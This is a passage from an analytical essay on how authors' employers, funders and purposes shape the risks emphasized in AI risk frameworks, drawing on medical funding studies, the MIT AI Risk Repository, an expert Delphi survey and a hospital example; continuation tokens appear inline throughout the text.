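| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The last column includes internships, consulting and support during graduate school. Another 118 professors gave too little information about their funding. If none of them had company money, the 52% in the first row would fall to 29%.

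Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so the table gives little reason to think that companies singled out ethics researchers. Companies may just have been funding AI research, including some by people who also wrote about ethics.

A bigger limitation is that the study does not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so it measures contact with company money but not its effect. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research. They point out that the tobacco industry's intentions became clear only when lawsuits exposed its internal documents. They also call their comparison with tobacco imperfect, partly because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They argue that researchers who need grants will adapt their questions to suit whoever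 pays, even if nobody intends this.

Funding can also influence a field without changing anyone's mind. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors describe "industrial selection", in which a company supports researchers who already hold views convenient to it and otherwise leaves them alone. The money helps them publish more and win promotion, so their views become more prominent even if each researcher is honest.

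### What medicine can and can't show

Critics of company funding often cite medicine, where the evidence is much better. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies with other sponsors. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

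Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It found no clear difference for harmful side effects, but it had only four papers on them. Ordinary flaws in method did not explain the gap, since sponsored studies were better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who received which treatment.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials*, which covers trials from 2019 to 2022, found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that combined industry money with other sources.

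The pattern has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal research on drugs that lower cholesterol and found larger benefits in the independent studies. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions in the drug's favor, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones.

These figures cover the answers researchers reach after choosing a question, while the claim about AI frameworks is about which questions authors choose. They therefore don't show that company funding makes AI researchers 1.27 times as likely to stress misuse. The study of social media research is a closer comparison, although its evidence is weaker.

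### In defense of industry expertise

Companies' involvement also has advantages. *Studying People to Study AI* stresses the value of their large-scale data and talented researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies give access to their systems. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) accepts that industry investment can substantially benefit society, but finds that industry-funded research is more insular.

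Bak-Coleman and his co-authors unintentionally strengthen this defense by arguing that companies are often the first to discover harm from their own products, as asbestos manufacturers did when their employees fell ill. If so, a company's researchers may know more than anyone else about which risks are serious. But their employer decides how much of this the public learns. One of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* suggested that companies doing risky research should become "more academic", which would keep the expertise and expose it to outside criticism.

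### Philanthropy and the AI safety community

Donor funding raises similar questions, though donors have different motives. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that grew out of effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to people in the distant future) and the study of existential risk. Its members meet through online forums and career advice, and they share methods such as forecasting. Research papers and prize competitions spread their ideas.

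People can therefore join the community as students and take its concerns into companies, universities and government. This would explain why safety researchers in different sectors worry about similar things. The explanation would be weaker if members began to emphasize different risks once they worked for different kinds of organization. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community sustains itself, but did not measure whether joining it changes which risks people write about.

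According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, researchers who worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but they may also have given up some of its strengths.

Concern about advanced AI seems to have come before most of the funding, which suggests that donors did not create it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events, starts in 2005 with the opening of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and records almost no money before 2014. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) became the first big donor in 2015, and its annual spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million that year to $81.7 million in 2021. This money probably did more to expand one group of researchers than to change anyone's mind. The early dates also count against the idea that AI companies invented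 fears about advanced AI as marketing.

Funding does not closely track research either. By the same dataset's estimate, interpretability research drew about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while governance received more funding relative to its publications. The interpretability mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies pay for much of this research through salaries, which don't appear as grants.

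The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave AI safety an estimated $32 million in 2022, before the exchange collapsed that November. Other donors and governments spent more afterward, so the collapse can't show whether concern about AI safety would persist without money.

Philanthropies can fund work that has no customers, and they can also invite disagreement. Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 to six winning entries in a 2023 contest for arguments that could influence its views on AI, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy called such openness to criticism good for the community. The contest counts in its favor, since few companies offer prizes for arguments against their assumptions. Still, the funder set the questions, and people who rejected its whole approach may never have entered.

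The line between donors and companies is also becoming less clear. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, another page on the forum, cites an estimate that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged shares worth about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever donated. Much of the future funding for independent safety research could therefore come from people whose wealth depends on an AI company.

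### The purpose of the document

A document's purpose determines most of the risks it covers, so usage policies concentrate on misuse regardless of which risks their authors fear most.

DeepMind's taxonomies support this, since they differ with the research question even though the employer is the same. Strauss and colleagues also support it with their finding that companies' risk disclosures contrast with the companies' own research.

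Different sectors seem to emphasize different risks even when they write the same type of document, so purpose alone probably doesn't explain the differences. In ethics principles, governments stressed jobs and growth much more than companies did, though some of the government documents were national strategies. The two sets of White House commitments, which differ on bias, are a clearer example.

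### Three ways to separate the explanations

Most of these explanations predict similar differences between typical company and university documents, but their predictions differ when one factor changes and the others stay roughly the same.

| Explanation | One author writes several types of document | One organization changes over time | One researcher changes employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Emphasis stays within the author's duties | Follows its duties | Changes |
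| Interest | Costly risks stay minor in all of them | Follows its business or leaders | Changes |
| Training | Stays the same | Changes slowly, as staff leave | Stays the same |
| Data | Stays the same | Follows its access to data | Changes |
| Funding and community | Stays the same | Follows its funders and recruits | Stays the same if the funder or community does |
| Purpose | Changes | Stays the same within each type | Stays the same within each type |

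The first comparison has the most evidence, which mainly supports purpose as the explanation. The risks that one company emphasizes can differ greatly between its research, its safety framework and its reports to investors. Companies' interests may still explain why several types of document omit the same risks. Companies gave unemployment little weight in their ethics principles, and none of the usage policies in AIR 2024 covered harm to workers. But Microsoft did mention employment when it warned investors about AI, so this omission isn't complete.

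For the second comparison, Strauss and colleagues point to OpenAI. Some of its early work examined how models behaved after release, but they think its focus later shifted toward existential risk and profitable products. This example doesn't show what caused the shift, because OpenAI's products, investors and staff changed in the same years. OpenAI's use of resources can also differ from its stated concerns. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, and disbanded the team the following May, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Its safety framework still tracks AI self-improvement.

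The British and American governments both narrowed the focus of their AI safety institutes less than two years after founding them. That was too soon for a new generation of staff with different training to explain the change. Political interest could explain it, since ministers and officials set the new priorities. A change in the institutes' responsibilities could also explain it, since a government can redefine an institute's duties whenever it likes.

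The third comparison, between what researchers wrote before and after moving between universities and companies, could be the most informative, but the evidence is thin. Strauss and colleagues did not make this comparison, though it could be done with public records of papers and employers. If researchers published less on misinformation after joining a company, training could not be the explanation. If they kept writing on the same topics, responsibility and interest would look like weaker explanations.

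People choose jobs that suit them, however, so a researcher who leaves for a company may already have been losing interest in fairness. Forced moves would be a better test. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and its remaining staff had to go elsewhere regardless of what they wanted to study.

A company can also control what its researchers publish without changing what they believe. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors say that Google fired the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Google said she had resigned. If a researcher in a similar dispute stayed and kept quiet, comparing publications alone would not reveal the company's control, so interviews would still be necessary.

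### The reviewers' own interests

The people who review frameworks also have employers, funders and communities. Slattery and colleagues state that their funder, Coefficient Giving, had no part in the research, and that two authors' jobs at Harmony Intelligence did not influence the study's design, classifications or conclusions. Their declaration does not mention that a third author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, although the title page lists his affiliation.

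Only one of the repository's 24 categories covers AI pursuing its own goals. If concern about advanced AI had shaped the categories, more of them would probably cover loss of control.

The repository's second scheme, which sorts risks by cause, is more open to this suspicion. Slattery and colleagues adapted it from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of the ways AI could become dangerous. They chose it because it was simple, comprehensive and often cited. The scheme includes the AI system itself as a possible cause, and they attribute 42% of the repository's risks to AI and 38% to people. Someone who studies discrimination might object that a biased hiring system reflects decisions by the people who built and bought it. Slattery and colleagues accept that the scheme simplifies such cases.

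Harmony Intelligence has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation to use the repository as a foundation for audits. The company sells evaluations and could gain if clients tested for 24 kinds of risk instead of three. The recommendation may still be right, and most of the paper's authors do not work for a company that sells evaluations.

According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million to found the Georgetown center that helped MIT map AI laws, $5.6 million to the Berkeley center where Critch and Russell worked, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Sorting these organizations by sector doesn't show that they share a donor. However, that donor does not seem to have determined what their frameworks emphasize, because OpenAI's three priorities, Critch and Russell's accountability tree and the repository's 24 categories are very different.

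Critics of industry deserve the same scrutiny. Strauss and colleagues, who work for the AI Disclosures Project, conclude that companies should disclose more. Schiff and colleagues are academics who grouped university documents with those of NGOs, and in their main text they judge that group more favorably than companies.

Authors with financial ties to industry can still criticize it. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla reports that he once interned at Google and receives money from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research center that gets about a third of its funds from industry. By the paper's own measure he has a financial tie to Big Tech, yet the paper compares the industry to tobacco companies.

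## Whether a single framework can be trusted

An author's employer or funder can influence which risks a framework emphasizes without making anything in it false. A reader may rely on a framework to list real risks, to list all of them, or to prioritize them correctly, and it can be trustworthy for one of these purposes but not the others.

Authorship matters least for judging whether a listed risk is real, because readers can often check. For example, they can look up test results showing that facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups. Risks that nobody has yet observed are harder to check, so readers rely more on the author's judgment. Even then, an author's interests can make a warning more believable, as when a company warns of bias in its own products rather than of dangers that only its products can prevent.

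No single framework can be trusted to be complete, whoever wrote it. Even the broadest framework that Slattery and colleagues reviewed omits four of their 24 risk categories. Authorship may suggest which risks a framework omits.

Authorship matters most when a framework ranks risks. To rank the risks of discrimination and biological weapons, an author needs evidence about both and must decide how to weigh very different harms. Evidence alone can't settle how to weigh them, so the author's values and interests can have more influence.

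### The argument against relying on one framework

The case against relying on a single framework has three premises:

1. Different types of author emphasize different risks.
2. Better evidence about the risks does not explain the differences.
3. People who use a framework treat the risks it leaves out as unimportant.

If all of these are true, anyone who relies on one framework will neglect some risks for no good reason.

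The evidence that emphasis varies with author type is mixed, since a document's purpose often predicts its emphasis better than its author's sector does. This hardly weakens the argument against relying on a single framework. A team that relies only on a usage policy will miss the same risks whether the policy is narrow because a company wrote it or because it is meant to restrict customers.

### Whether better evidence explains the differences

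Authors may emphasize the risks they know best. For example, OpenAI investigates influence operations that use its products, and labor ministries have employment records. If each author writes about what it knows, the differences between frameworks reflect a sensible division of work.

An author's expertise is a good reason to believe what they write about a particular risk, but not to accept their ranking of risks. A company may have excellent evidence of how much its model could help hackers, but it would need equally good evidence about discrimination to conclude that hacking matters more.

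Some differences between frameworks are also hard to explain by evidence. The White House's voluntary commitments listed bias as a risk in 2023 but no longer did by 2026, although no one had shown that AI systems had stopped being biased.

Another objection is that judging a claim by its source can be a fallacy. Suppose a company reports that its model gives little help to people who want to build biological weapons. If the company publishes its tests in full, outside experts can judge them on their merits, and rejecting sound tests because a company ran them would be a mistake. If it publishes only the conclusion, readers must rely mostly on the company's word, so its interests and track record are relevant evidence.

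If a company wrote a framework, that is a good reason to check whether it omits harm to workers, but the only way to find out is to read it.

### How readers treat omissions

The premise about readers has the least evidence. On the website for its AI risk project, MIT quotes a user who calls the work "your one-stop shop" for understanding AI risk. This is a testimonial about a synthesis of many frameworks, so it shows only that some people like the idea of a single source.

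Slattery and colleagues encourage relying on a single framework to some extent by suggesting that organizations use their 24 categories as a checklist in design reviews. But they also tell people in narrow fields, such as medical diagnostics, that a specialized taxonomy might serve them better.

Many authors are open about what they leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues put the word "catastrophic" in their title, and Anthropic states that other policies deal with risks outside its safety framework. Readers who notice such statements have no reason to think the missing risks are unimportant.

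However, a manager who copies a framework's list of risks into a spreadsheet may leave out the scope statement. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving product teams the same framework, some with the scope statement and some without, and asking them to list the risks of a new product.

This is therefore a strong argument against using one framework as a complete checklist, and a fairly strong one against adopting its priorities. It is not a reason to doubt the risks the framework lists.

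### Combining frameworks

The usual remedy is to consult several frameworks. Suppose each one covers 8 of the 24 categories, chosen independently at random. Any one framework then misses a given category two thirds of the time, and the expected coverage of $n$ frameworks is:

$$24 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n\right)$$

Three frameworks would cover about 17 categories and five would cover about 21.

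Authors do not choose risk categories at random, though. If five authors each picked eight categories from the same ten, their frameworks together would cover at most ten. If all five picked the same eight, the last four frameworks would add no new categories.

The repository allows a more realistic estimate, because Slattery and colleagues report the share of frameworks that mention each category. If that share is $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ randomly drawn frameworks mentions the category is $1-(1-p)^n$. The last column of the table shows the sum of these probabilities for all 24 categories.

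| Frameworks consulted | Expected coverage if authors chose at random | Expected coverage for frameworks drawn from the repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 19.5 |

Combining frameworks therefore works almost as well in practice as in theory, as long as the reader picks them at random from a varied collection. The categories still missing tend to be those that almost all frameworks omit. Five random frameworks would all omit risks from interacting AI systems about 70% of the time, and AI welfare about 86% of the time.

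Frameworks by similar authors can overlap more than independent ones would. The three DeepMind taxonomies led by Laura Weidinger cover 13, 13 and 15 categories. Together they cover only 15, because the broadest includes every category in the other two, whereas three independent lists of those lengths would cover about 22.

Narrower documents can do better in combination if their authors have different concerns. A 2023 paper on the social impact of generative AI, led by Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, covers nine categories. The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues covers six, and Peking University's survey of AI alignment covers three. Together, the three documents cover 16 categories.

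Two well-chosen frameworks can together cover all 24 categories. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy includes toxic content, privacy violations, fraud and other everyday harms that Uuk and colleagues leave out of their taxonomy of systemic risks. Their taxonomy includes AI system security, loss of control and AI welfare, which DeepMind's lacks.

This result may overstate how well the two documents cover AI risks. Both probably fit the repository's categories unusually well, because those categories grew out of the DeepMind taxonomy and Uuk is one of the repository's authors. A document may also need only one entry in a category to count as covering it, and the 24 categories do not include every possible risk.

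### Why counting mentions does not rank risks

The number of frameworks that mention a risk measures only how many authors thought it worth listing, not how likely or severe it is. The most frequently mentioned risks are therefore not necessarily the most important.

Repetition also inflates counts of how many frameworks mention a risk, as when the same team lists discrimination in three overlapping taxonomies. The counts depend on which types of document a collection includes, and they understate new risks because older frameworks were written before anyone had thought of them.

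### A survey of 272 experts

A more direct way to set priorities is to ask experts how bad each risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about the repository's 24 categories.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

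The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and organizations do nothing more to reduce them. The last column gives the share of the repository's frameworks that mention each risk.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 26% |
| Competitive pressure | 3.49 | 16.6% | 21% |
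| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 60% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 41% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 37% |

Competitive pressure, the danger that developers or countries cut corners in a race, has one of the highest severity scores, yet only about a fifth of frameworks mention it. Unfair discrimination, which more frameworks mention than any other risk, is not among the five most severe.

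The order within the table means little, since the scores differ by at most 0.05 points. The choice of measure matters more. AI pursuing its own goals is not in the top five by average severity, but experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than they gave false information. Someone mainly worried about worst cases would rank it higher.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. When they assumed that governments and organizations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Competitive pressure fell to 7%. A reader looking for risks that need more than ordinary precautions would therefore get a different list from one looking for the worst risks today.

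These probabilities may be too high. Some experts signed up through a public form, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues also note that in long-range forecasting, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The experts rated severity only in their own areas, where they may be especially worried.

But specialists don't always rate their own subject highly. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the whole panel chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, but 20th when the risks were ranked by the severity ratings of people who knew each subject. This could mean outsiders overestimate the problem, or that the severity scale doesn't measure what worries them about it.

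The panel disagreed about its top concerns. Only 26.8% of experts chose cyberattacks and weapons, the most common choice. If each expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen any given risk.

Experts disagreed most about the severity of risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI and concentration of power. They can base estimates for cybercrime partly on past losses. Evidence could therefore explain why frameworks differ on cybercrime, but for unprecedented risks, authors have to use theory and judgment where evidence is missing.

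The scale also builds in value judgments. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. They left AI welfare out of their main figures because the scale had no place for harm to AI systems, and they warn that the low ratings for AI welfare should not be read as a sign that it is unimportant.

### Whether experts' employers made a difference

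Saeri and colleagues recorded where experts worked but did not report results by employer, so the survey doesn't show whether people in companies, universities and governments have different priorities. The published breakdown of employers covers 227 people. Universities employed 102 of them, other research organizations 54, governments 12, and companies 39, including 9 at frontier AI companies.

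The data are public, so another researcher could make the comparison, but the samples are small. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and if they matched the panel overall, just one of them would work at a frontier AI company. The question about top concerns is more promising because every expert could choose from all the risks. But if about a quarter of experts chose a given risk, the gap between university and company employees would have to exceed roughly 16 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

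The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey, reviewed its design, and employs two of its many co-authors. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. The bank has no obvious stake in how misalignment ranks against pollution, but it may have one in the finding that finance is among the three most vulnerable sectors.

### A hospital chooses its frameworks

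Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that marks possible tumors on X-rays. Its staff are considering three frameworks: IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*, the generative AI profile from the US standards institute NIST, and DeepMind's *Model evaluation for extreme risks*.

An organization's position may influence which risks its framework emphasizes. IBM sells software for managing AI risks, so a long list of risks may suit it. NIST is a government agency whose political instructions have changed since it published the profile, so a later edition might cover bias less. DeepMind builds advanced models. These facts aren't reasons to reject a framework, but they can help readers decide what to check.

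Purpose and stated scope narrow the choice more. DeepMind's paper is about testing powerful models for extreme dangers, and an X-ray tool is not one of those models. NIST's profile covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The profile would be relevant if the X-ray tool also drafted reports for doctors, but less so if the tool only marks suspicious areas.

To look for omissions, the staff then pick the six repository categories that seem most relevant to a diagnostic tool and check which of them Slattery and colleagues found in each framework.

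| Risk | Example in the hospital | IBM | NIST | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance | The system misses more tumors in some groups of patients | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of privacy | Patients' records leak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security flaws | An attacker tampers with the results | Yes | No | No |
| Overreliance | A doctor accepts a wrong result without checking | Yes | Yes | No |
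| Lack of robustness | The system fails on images from a new scanner | Yes | No | No |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can find out why it made a mistake | Yes | Yes | No |

A document marked "no" for a risk in this table may still mention it, so a "no" is a reason to read the document. For example, NIST's description of harmful bias mentions differences in performance between groups, but the repository allows each entry only one category.

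IBM's list is the best starting point of the three, despite the company's commercial interest. It omits weapons and the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. Those gaps matter little for a tool that reads X-rays but would be serious for a company training a frontier model.

The hospital still needs a medical framework. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that covered only one sector, so none of the frameworks in their collection is likely to explain how many missed tumors are acceptable or how a radiologist should check the system's work. The hospital also has duties that a developer's framework may not cover. One expert in the survey argued that the organization using an AI system is primarily responsible for privacy, because it decides what data to enter and how long to keep it.

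The survey's overall ranking is of limited use in setting the hospital's priorities, since a hospital can do little about competition between AI developers. The survey's ratings by sector are more helpful. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts considered health care highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance.

Another expert described how unequal performance can harm patients. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups, so patients in those groups may miss out on a transplant and die waiting. But the expert also asked what the formula should be compared with, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. Similarly, the hospital should test the X-ray system on its own patients, group by group, and compare the results with how often its radiologists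 miss tumors without it.
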